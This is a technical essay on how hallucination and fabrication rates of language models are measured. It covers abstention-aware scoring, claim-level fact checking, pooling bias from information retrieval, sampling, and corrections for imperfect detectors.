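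Accuracy rewards guessing, because a guess may be right and loses no points if it is wrong. In the net score, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so a guess raises the score on average only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer subtracted three times as much, the threshold would be 75%. A model that never answered would get a net score of 0, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested, because only three scored above zero.

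The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This does not mean that Astra gets most questions wrong, because the rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

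The table converts these rates into shares of all questions. It also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above. Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable's, so it must lie between Opus's and Fable's.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Net score |
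|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | between 65% and 79% | 59% | about 12% to 20% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more and so has fewer questions to guess at. A model's rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gives the same 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%.

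Other tests use the same term for a different fraction. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides wrong answers by all responses, including refusals. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were each right 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer much more often. Their rates would be about 49% and 96% under the AA-Omniscience formula. A model that declines too often is of little use, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

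A model's willingness to guess can also change quickly and can depend on its settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort.

### Mistakes in a key of right answers

If the stored answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked as hallucinating. This probably matters most for cautious models, which give few wrong answers of their own. Suppose 3% of the stored answers are wrong and every model is marked wrong on those questions. Those questions would account for 30% of the errors recorded for a model with 10 answers marked wrong per 100 questions, but only 10% for a model with 30.

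Something like this may have happened to Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier set of questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that set by removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones, and revising those that were ambiguous or faulty. Argon's rate fell to 4%, while Astra's fell only to 50%. Faulty questions would explain why only Argon, the cautious model, improved so much, but so many questions changed that other explanations are possible.

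The questions also have to be hard enough to separate the leading models, so Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from many companies before choosing the final set. SimpleQA's filtering mainly disadvantaged OpenAI's models, and testing on many companies' models spreads that disadvantage.

The bigger limitation of short-answer tests is that people seldom ask an assistant for just one number. A model that declines to guess the heating value of coke may still invent a study when it writes a page of medical advice, and a short-answer test can't show whether it does.

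### Taking a long answer apart

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the best-known method for longer text in *FActScore* (2023). They had models write biographies, split each one into statements that contain a single fact, and checked the statements against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Their checker, SAFE, works like this:

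1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "the trial" with "the RECOVERY trial".
3. It drops facts that have nothing to do with the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a search query, reads the results, and searches again if it needs more.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

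SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers looked again at 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE had been right in 76.

Later methods change individual steps. *VeriScore* (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, leaving out opinions and advice. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one small model to extract and check all the claims together, because checking them one at a time is slow. *MedScore* (2026) adapts the splitting to medical answers and can check the claims against a clinical collection instead of the open web.

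The answers to the dexamethasone question show the advantage of checking every claim over using a rubric. Answer A makes four claims, about the daily dose, the length of the course, the trial and the patients who benefited, and a search would support all of them. Answer C makes the same four and adds the made-up Lisbon study, which did not lower its score under the small rubric. If a checker splits the Lisbon sentence into two claims, one that the study took place and one about its result, answer C has 4 supported claims out of 6, or 67%.

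That percentage depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims. If it treats the Lisbon sentence as one claim, answer C scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. If it separates the city, the number of patients, the dose and the result, the score is 4 out of 8, or 50%, although the answer still contains one invented study. Padding can also raise the score. With the Lisbon sentence counted as one claim, adding 14 true statements, such as that dexamethasone is a steroid, would bring answer C to 18 out of 19, or about 95%. Two systems' percentages are therefore comparable only if the same checker splits both systems' answers, and even then filler may raise a wordy system's score. The number of false claims per answer is a useful second figure because true filler doesn't change it.

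### Rewarding content as well as accuracy

A system could score 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. To prevent this, Wei, Yang and colleagues combined the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the answer contains enough of them. Let S be the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a reader would want:

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

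recall at K = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If S is zero, the score is zero. The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both parts are high. The table applies this formula to four answers with two choices of K.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1 at 10 | F1 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the dose and the length of the course | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
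| Answer A | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Answer C | 4 | 2 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A longer answer with four false claims | 12 | 4 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If K is 10, the answer with four false claims scores highest and the flawless answer A scores far lower, but if K is 4, answer A scores highest. F1 at K measures both how informative and how accurate an answer is. A system can therefore raise its score while fabricating more, so F1 at K shouldn't be used as a fabrication rate.

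The choice of K also brings back a little of the pooling, because K is based on the models tested. Wei, Yang and colleagues set it to 64 in one comparison and 178 in another, the median and maximum number of facts in their models' answers. If later models write much longer answers, more answers will reach the limit, and the score will no longer distinguish them by how much they tell the reader. Recalculating K for the later models would put their scores on a different scale from the earlier ones.

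Recall at K only counts claims. An answer with 64 true statements about steroids gets full recall even if the dose isn't among them.

### When a search finds nothing

A checker can find evidence for a claim, evidence against it, or nothing useful. SAFE has no separate category for the third result, so it counts a claim without evidence as unsupported, which lowers the score. Testers could instead count such claims as supported or leave them out of the score.

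Suppose that two models each make 100 claims. Model P keeps to well-documented facts, while Model Q includes more local and specialised details.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence for them | 90 | 74 |
| Claims with evidence against them | 6 | 4 |
| Claims with no evidence either way | 4, of which 2 are false | 22, of which 2 are false |
| True error rate | 8% | 6% |
| Measured rate if claims without evidence count as false | 10% | 26% |
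| Measured rate if they count as true | 6% | 4% |
| Measured rate if they are left out | 6.3% | 5.1% |

Counting claims without evidence as false makes Q look much worse than P, although Q is slightly better. Pooling puts a search engine at the same disadvantage when it finds relevant documents that nobody has read. The other two rules rank the models correctly here. But if Q had invented 12 of the 22 claims, its true error rate would be 16%, twice that of P, and both rules would still rank Q ahead.

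These lenient rules are especially risky for fabrications. If a model gives the wrong dose, a search will usually find the right one, which contradicts it. But if a model invents a study in Lisbon, the search finds nothing, because nobody publishes a page saying that a study never took place. Invented sources therefore end up in the same category as true but obscure claims.

The FActScore results may contain some of this bias. Min and colleagues found more unsupported claims in biographies of less famous people. Models probably do make more errors about these people, but Wikipedia's articles on them also tend to be shorter, so a true detail is less likely to appear there.

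The 64 human evaluations reviewed by Schmidtová and colleagues were also generally vague about whether a statement has to contradict the evidence to count as a hallucination, or whether being unverifiable is enough. In 11 papers, it was unclear which source the evaluators had checked the output against.

The best solution is to search sources complete enough that a missing entry is evidence of fabrication. A registry of software packages is complete, so a package that isn't in it doesn't exist. A good index of medical journals is nearly complete for published trials, but an ordinary web search for a village's history is not. Testers can also report claims without evidence separately, which gives readers the range that the true rate must lie in, 4% to 26% for Q.

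### A test on errors that rubrics had missed

Farrow and colleagues tried a simplified version of SAFE on some of the planted medical errors described earlier. They used 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric gave the original and altered answers the same positive score. The pairs covered 11 of the 13 error types and left out omissions.

The checker picked out the planted error as a separate claim in 88.7% of the pairs, and it flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported. Together, these rates mean it caught about 78% of the errors, or 295 of 380. It did best on invented evidence, wrong doses and extra diagnoses. This is strong evidence that claim checking adds to what a rubric can detect, since the rubric had detected none of these errors.

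But the checker also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct. Others may be false alarms, and even a low false-alarm rate could produce such a figure. If an answer makes 20 true claims and the checker wrongly flags 4% of true claims, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. With 60 claims it is 91%. A test that counts answers with any flagged claim will therefore penalize long answers, even if the checker is right about nearly every claim.

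With this many false alarms, a single flag is hard to interpret. If flags on the planted error were independent of flags on the rest of the answer, about 90% of the altered answers would have at least one flag, compared with 55% of the originals. In the experiment, the researchers knew which claim was planted, but in an ordinary test somebody would have to read the flagged claims, or estimate how often the checker is wrong and adjust for it (a correction covered in the next section).

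Farrow and colleagues think better sources would help and point to MedScore's clinical collection, but they did not try it because of the cost of computing and of verifying so many claims. Cost is a serious obstacle for long answers in general. At three searches per claim, an answer with 60 claims takes 180 searches, and a test with 1,000 such answers takes 180,000 for each model.

Claim checking treats new models more fairly than a list of errors does. The checker may miss a fifth of the fabrications, but not because they came from a model the tester had not examined. The bias can remain indirectly if the checker is itself a language model. When search results are unclear, it may rely on its training and accept a falsehood that it learned from the same data as the model under test. Related models could then gain an advantage, whereas a list of errors would tend to put them at a disadvantage.

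### Subtracting the errors people made before AI

Another way to deal with false alarms is to measure how often they occurred before there were any AI fabrications to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for references in scientific papers. They examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (mostly social science) and PubMed Central, which contains published medical and biological articles. They narrowed the references down in stages:

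1. They looked up each title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removed items that were unlikely to be academic references, such as web pages, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The model tidied titles that the software had read badly, and a second lookup reduced the share to 1.54%.
4. They searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

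Topaz and colleagues, in their study of invented biomedical references, treated a title that matched nothing as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues don't, because some references failed to match long before chatbots existed. The failures came from odd formatting or from real works that the databases lack. The share of such references was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply in 2023. The researchers take the earlier level as the error rate of their own method and subtract it:

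estimated share of invented references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before AI

If 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match before and 14 do now, about 4 in 1,000 are probably invented. The method estimates this rate without a list of invented titles, but it can't identify which 4 of the 14 are invented. The table shows the estimates for August 2025.

| Archive | Share of references that don't exist | Number that month |
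|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four archives.

The subtraction is valid only if ordinary failures would have stayed at the old level. The estimate would be too high if researchers began citing more works that the databases don't cover, and too low if AI tools reduced ordinary failures by making reference lists tidier. Two findings support the AI explanation. Fields where more abstracts show signs of AI writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and so do individual papers with such signs.

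The researchers consider their figure a lower bound because they check only titles. A real title with invented authors passes, as does a real paper that doesn't support the claim attached to it. On Google Scholar, they also count a reference as valid if several papers cite a work with the same title, so an invented title that several authors copied would pass. This is probably uncommon as long as models keep inventing different titles, but it could become more common. Of the unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues attribute to AI in bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the published article. A checker that looks only for mentions of a study could eventually count such articles as evidence that the study exists.

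This design measures the fabrications that remain in the literature after authors have removed the ones they noticed, so it can't rank the models that produced them. To compare models, a tester could run the same checker on answers that experts had written and verified. The share of claims flagged in those answers would serve as the baseline, as the pre-AI rate does here.

### What a claim checker cannot see

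A checker can only examine claims that the answer makes. An answer may recommend dexamethasone without saying that it helped only patients on oxygen or a ventilator, and every claim in the answer may still be supported. Farrow and colleagues had to exclude omissions from their test for this reason.

Splitting a text into claims also removes the connections between sentences. RECOVERY enrolled some patients who needed no oxygen, and deaths fell among patients overall. A checker would correctly support both statements, but a reader who sees them together may conclude that the patients who needed no oxygen also benefited, which the trial did not find.

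Some claims have no public source to check. A model's summary of a patient's notes or a company's accounts may include an invented blood test or payment, which a web search can't expose. The tester needs the original documents. Checking against them can be better than a web search, because the summary has no basis for including a payment that isn't in the accounts, even if the payment was really made.

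Artificial Analysis uses this approach in a test of legal work that it runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 private tasks. Three judges grade each piece of work against a rubric and can penalise it for a missing clause or an overlooked deadline. A separate check compares the work with the documents supplied for the task. Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Under that rule, answer C would get no marks if the judges considered the Lisbon study material. However, the rule treats one material fabrication the same as ten, and somebody still has to decide which fabrications are material.

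## Which corrections from information retrieval carry over?

Checking every claim in every answer takes a lot of work, but checking only for a fixed list of errors misses too many. Search evaluators faced a similar choice and developed several ways to correct scores without reading every document. These methods can work for fabrications too, but they save less effort because a model can write a new false claim every time it answers, while a search engine can only return documents that already exist.

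### Judging whatever a newcomer adds

The simplest correction is to extend the key. When a new search engine arrives, evaluators keep all the earlier judgments and judge only the documents it returned that nobody has judged before. Nelson and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their eleven systems returned many of the same documents, so judging each document once took about a third as many judgments as evaluating every system separately. They also used the method at JPMorganChase to compare 62 versions of a search system for financial news, which took about 766,000 judgments instead of 3.8 million and cost about $800.

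Leaving one family's unique documents unjudged had put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and judging those documents corrected all 19. This result was guaranteed because the researchers had defined the right order as the one they got with every document judged. Their comparison with human judgments is more informative. GPT-4.1's judgments and human judgments gave the same NDCG@10 order for 78% to 91% of pairs, depending on the set of questions, and most of the disagreements were between systems that the human judgments couldn't reliably separate either. So this method removes the bias caused by gaps in the key, but not any errors the judge makes.

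For fabrications, the equivalent is to check every claim in a new system's answers that the key doesn't already cover. In the earlier example, system C made 100 claims, and the key covered 69 of them, 66 true and 3 false. Checking the other 31 would reveal the 9 missing fabrications and give the true error rate of 12%. This takes about a third of the work of a full check, mostly because the key already covers so many of the true claims.

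Claims are harder for a program to match than documents, which have ID numbers, because models state the same claim in different words. A matching program that confused 60 mg with 6 mg would accept a dangerous dose as already verified. Models also write new claims each time they run, so the old systems need further checks whenever someone reruns them. Checkers have to be as thorough with the old systems as with the new one. If the key contained only the errors that people happened to notice in A's and B's answers, fully checking C would bias the comparison against C.

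Evaluators who can't judge everything have to choose what to judge. In *Fixed-Cost Pooling Strategies*, Lipani, Losada and colleagues (2021) compared 22 methods of choosing documents on nine TREC collections and found that the method significantly affected how much judging an unbiased collection would require.

### Reporting a range

Checkers can't settle some claims even after a search. If they examine 100 claims and find 80 true and 6 false, with 14 unsettled, the error rate is at least 6% and at most 20%. Reporting this range requires no assumption about the 14.

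Some search scores come with a similar range. One is rank-biased precision, which Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, compare with other measures. It models a reader who looks at the top result and then continues from each result to the next with probability p:

rank-biased precision = (1 − p) × (g₁ + g₂p + g₃p² + …)

Here g₁ is 1 if the top document is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the other ranks. If p is 0.5, the ranks have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. Suppose the documents at ranks 1 and 3 are relevant, the one at rank 4 is irrelevant, and nobody has judged the one at rank 2 or any below rank 4. The known part of the score is 0.625. The unjudged ranks have a total weight of 0.3125, called the residual, so the full score lies between 0.625 and 0.9375.

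Average precision has no such simple residual, because it divides by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, which nobody knows for certain. A fabrication rate is more like rank-biased precision, because calculating it doesn't require knowing how many fabrications were possible. Each of the 100 claims has a weight of 1/100, so the residual is the 14% that the checkers couldn't settle.

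A range also shows which comparisons are safe. A system with a range of 2% to 5% is better than one with a range of 6% to 20%, but a system with a range of 8% to 12% could be better or worse than the second. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, criticizes evaluators for ignoring this uncertainty when they average scores over many queries, and works out how the average would vary if every unjudged document had the same chance of being relevant. If each of the 14 unsettled claims had a 30% chance of being false, the expected error rate would be 6% + 0.3 × 14%, or 10.2%. But it's hard to justify using a single probability for fabrications, because one model's unsettled claims may be mostly invented studies and another's mostly true but obscure facts.

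*Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010) estimates a separate probability for each unjudged document, partly from how similar it is to documents that people have judged. This would probably work less well for claims, because an invented trial can read like a real one. The paper's simpler measure, "reuse", is more useful here. It is the share of a new system's top results that somebody has already judged. If a fabrication key also stores the claims that checkers found true, a tester can calculate the same figure for each model. Model C's reuse would be 69%, whereas a pooled system's would be close to 100% on the answers used to build the key. A gap that large would be a reason not to compare the two scores directly.

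### Sampling at random

With random sampling, each item has a known chance of selection, and each selected item also represents others that nobody read. An item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten items.

Suppose a model's answers contain N claims. For each claim i, let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true, and let πᵢ be the chance that the checker selects it. Let sᵢ be 1 if the checker does select it and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of fabrications is

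estimate = sum of (sᵢ × yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) over all N claims

If the checker drew many samples, the average value of sᵢ would be πᵢ, since that is how often claim i would be selected. Each term in the sum would therefore average πᵢ × yᵢ ÷ πᵢ, which is yᵢ, and the whole sum would average the true number of false claims. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, though the estimate from a single sample can still be far from the true number.

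*Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result for many search scores. The main condition is that every item that could add to the score has some chance of being selected. Reweighting therefore can't repair a rubric of specific faults, because a fabrication that no rubric item describes has no chance of being counted and so can't be given a larger weight.

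Claims don't all need the same chance of being checked. Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 claims cite a source. The checker reads half of these and a tenth of the other 800, 180 in all, and finds 20 false claims that cite a source and 4 that don't. Dividing each count by the share of claims read gives an estimate of 20 ÷ 0.5 + 4 ÷ 0.1 = 80 false claims, or 8%. Dividing 24 by 180 would give 13%, which is too high because the checker read a larger share of the claims likely to be false. The 95% range around the estimate is wide, from about 4% to 12%, mainly because each of the 4 false claims without a source counts as ten. Schnabel and colleagues show that it is most efficient to sample items in proportion to how much they are expected to add to the score. Their methods generally needed at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling methods.

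Video search evaluators have used sampling for years. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) describes their use of an extended form of inferred average precision, a method that Yilmaz and Aslam published in 2006. It estimates the precision at each relevant clip from a sample of the clips ranked above it. The organisers sampled the top of each list more heavily because those clips affect the score most. They could also look at clips further down the lists than those in earlier pools.

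Average precision is a ratio of two estimated quantities, so its estimate from a sample is slightly biased. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) notes that this bias tends to be small and to shrink as the sample grows. A fabrication rate avoids this problem if the tester has counted all the claims, because only the number of false claims has to be estimated.

Soboroff's *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* describes a 2006 TREC event at which assessors judged a shallow pool of documents and then a random sample of further documents. The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool. The difference alone doesn't show which ranking was better, because pools can be biased and samples are noisy.

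Sampling is probably the most useful of these corrections for measuring fabrications, but testers can't reuse a sample as search evaluators can. Evaluators can sample and judge a document before a new search engine exists, and their judgment still applies when that engine returns the document. A sample of older models' answers can't include claims that a new model hasn't written yet, so testers need a new sample for each new model.

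### Adjusting the newcomer's score

Evaluators can estimate how much gaps in the key have lowered a new system's score and adjust the score instead of extending the key. One way is to add the average loss from the leave-out-uniques test to the new system's score. This assumes that the new system resembles the pooled systems, an assumption Webber and Park (2009) call problematic in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*.

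Adding the average loss on AQUAINT would have raised the newcomer score of the run sab05ror1 from 0.202 to only about 0.209, far below the 0.266 it earned as a pooled run.

Webber and Park propose judging all systems fully on a shared set of topics, measuring how much score a new system loses there, and using that loss to adjust its score on the other topics. This no longer requires the new system to resemble the others, but it assumes that the system's loss on the shared topics is typical of its loss on the rest. The method markedly reduced the error in their experiments with TREC collections.

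For fabrications, the adjustment would go in the opposite direction. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a check against the list finds 0.3 fabrications per answer for C and 1.0 for A. Checkers then examine every claim in both systems' answers to 50 randomly chosen questions. They find that the list missed 0.9 fabrications per answer for C and none for A. C's adjusted figure is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so C correctly ranks below A. Using A's result to adjust C would have added nothing and left C wrongly ranked above A.

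### Correcting an imperfect detector

A detector is a program or model that flags claims it considers false. It can examine millions of claims, but it misses some fabrications and flags some true claims. Testers can correct for both kinds of mistake if they know the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, and its recall, the share of all fabrications that it flags:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

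Suppose a detector flags 5% of 10,000 claims as fabricated, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. Of its 500 flags, 300 are correct. Those 300 are half of all the fabrications, so there are 600 in total, and the true rate is 6%.

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used this formula for eleven open models in 30 languages. They counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and estimated that the models hallucinated 7% to 12% of their tokens on average. To measure precision and recall, they had GPT-4 write passages and then plant errors in them. For five languages, people also labelled the errors in these passages.

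The detector scored higher against GPT-4's labels than against people's. Its recall on the planted errors was 87.8% in German and 74.8% in Arabic, compared with 74.1% and 53.4% on the errors that people marked. Precision was also higher against GPT-4's labels, which counteracts the effect of higher recall in the formula. Using GPT-4's labels instead of people's would raise the estimated rate for German by about a third and lower the one for Arabic by about a tenth. Across five languages and three models, the estimates based on the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.83, which ul Islam and colleagues take as support for using GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the rates themselves are right. Both sets of labels are also for passages written by GPT-4, so neither shows how well the detector finds the tested models' own errors.

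### Why known errors overstate recall

In the example with 600 fabrications, suppose that half are of kinds the testers already know about and half are not. The detector catches 80% of the known kinds, perhaps because its developers trained it on them, but only 20% of the others. Its true recall is 50%. A tester who measures recall only on known errors gets 80%, and the corrected rate is 5% × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75%, well below the true 6%. In general,

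corrected rate = true rate × true recall ÷ measured recall

so overstating recall always makes the corrected rate too low, if the other figures are right.

Differences in recall this large do occur. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested a detector of invented figures on 50 human-labelled samples. The detector found 98.9% of the overt errors but missed 46.6% of a subtler kind, mostly bare amounts such as "3.3 billion". A tester who knew only about the overt kind would have concluded that it missed almost nothing.

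A detector's recall can also differ between models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same kinds of factual questions three times each. Between 16% and 77% of the wrong answers stayed the same, depending on the model and the set of questions. Detectors that look for inconsistent answers have trouble with these repeated errors. If a detector caught 80% of the changing errors and 30% of the repeated ones, its recall would be 72% where 16% of errors were repeated and about 42% where 77% were. Using one model's recall to correct another's error rate would therefore reintroduce the uneven coverage that the correction was meant to remove.

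Precision doesn't transfer well either, because it depends on how common fabrications are. The detector in the example raises 200 false alarms on 9,400 true claims, about 2.1%. On a model that fabricates only 2% of its claims, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag about 3.1% of claims, and only a third of the flags would be right. Reusing the old precision of 0.6 would give a corrected fabrication rate of 3.7% instead of the true 2%.

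Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this by using a correction from 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For fabrications, it becomes

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

This correction still works when fabrications become rarer or more common, as long as the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates.

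Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a grader's error rates differ between models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions, and Mistral Large graded the answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Grader's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −4.6 |
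| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate human-labelled sample for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the grader scored it lower, and the shared correction made that gap much larger. The grader was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. Using separate samples for the two models restored the right order but exaggerated Gemma's lead. In mathematics, Fiedler's checks had found no clear difference in how well the grader graded the two models, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie into an apparent win for Qwen.

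### Combining a grader with a human-checked sample

The separate samples in Fiedler's study used a form of prediction-powered inference, a method published in 2023 for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. In its simplest form, a grader examines every claim, people check a random sample of the same model's claims, and the sample is used to correct the grader:

estimate = grader's rate on all claims + (people's rate − grader's rate) on the sample

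This has the same structure as the adjustment for C, with a grader in place of the list. Suppose the grader flags 5% of 10,000 claims. People check 500 of them at random and find 30 false (6%), and the grader flagged 25 of the same 500 (5%). The estimate is 5% + (6% − 5%) = 6%. This method doesn't assume that the grader is equally good with every model, because it corrects each model's estimate using that model's own sample.

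A refined version multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor that depends on how well it matches people's judgments. If the grader is useless, the factor falls to zero and the estimate is the rate people found in the sample. If people checked 500 claims without a grader, the margin of error would be about 2.1 percentage points. Adding the detector with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5 would cut it only to about 1.8, while a detector with a precision and recall of 0.9 would cut it to about 0.9.

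Lee and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human-checked claims differ from those being scored. Testers can avoid this by drawing the claims to check at random from the answers they are scoring, but they then need a new sample for each model. Using earlier results to choose what to check next could save effort, but most of the methods assume that testers don't do this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to people's choices between pairs of models, where earlier results determine which pair to compare next.

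These methods assume that people's verdicts are correct. Someone who accepts a claim about a Lisbon study because it sounds plausible will miss the same fabrication as the grader, so the people checking the sample need time and good sources.

### A leave-out-uniques test for negative items

None of these corrections shows how badly an existing list of faults treats newcomers. Researchers could measure that by adapting the leave-out-uniques test to negative rubric items, leaving out one model family at a time:

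1. Choose questions without looking at how any model answers them, and collect answers from several families, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen.
2. Have checkers examine every claim, or a random sample of each model's claims, to estimate how many fabrications each model really made.
3. Have other people write negative items from the answers, as rubric authors normally would, and record every family whose answers contain each fault.
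4. For one family, remove the items whose faults appear only in that family's answers. Score its models with the remaining items, then put the removed items back and repeat for the next family.
5. Compare each family's score as a newcomer with its score under the full list and with the checkers' count.

This test leaves out whole model families, as the stricter version of the original test does. If it left out only one version of Claude, that version's errors could stay on the list because another version had made them too.

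Suppose family A makes 10 fabrications, B makes 8 and C makes 12, and the full list contains all of them. A and C share two, B and C share one, and A and B share one.

| Family left out | True errors | Errors still on the list | Coverage | Apparent place | True place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 30% | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 1st | 1st |
| C | 12 | 3 | 25% | 1st | 3rd |

If each family looks best when it is the newcomer, that would confirm that the bias reverses when the key lists errors. The researchers should report the largest change as well as the average, since the average on AQUAINT did not show how much sab05ror1 had lost.

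The checkers' count is needed because the original test can't detect documents that every system missed. If the rubric authors overlooked the same invented study in every family's answers, removing items would change nothing, but the count would show that the full list was incomplete. The researchers could also score a second set of answers from each model. If even the full list covered few of the errors in a family's new answers, that would mean the family's errors change between runs, so leaving it out would not be the only cause of low coverage.

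Leaving out one family would barely affect a broad item such as "cites a source that does not exist", because the item would stay on the list if any other family had invented a source. The researchers should therefore report results for broad and specific items separately.

Checking the claims would take the most work. If twelve models each answered 200 questions with 20 claims per answer, they would produce 48,000 claims. A random tenth would be 4,800, or 400 per model. If a model's true error rate were 10%, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is too wide to rank models with similar rates, but narrow enough to show whether a list covers a quarter of a new model's fabrications or nearly all of them.

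## Can the number of unseen errors be estimated?

Checkers miss some of the fabrications in the answers they read, and a model will make new ones in later answers. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, because some stay hidden. Ecologists and statisticians estimate how many items are unseen from how often the same items turn up more than once. Some of their methods estimate how many errors remain in a fixed set of answers, and others estimate how often new errors will appear.

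### Two reviewers

Suppose that two people independently check the same answers. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If that reviewer finds 30% of all errors, then the 30 on the second list are 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 errors, so they both missed about 42 of the estimated 100. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, because they catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

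The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. In the next example, some errors are much easier to find than others.

| | Errors that exist | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Hard errors | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| All errors | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

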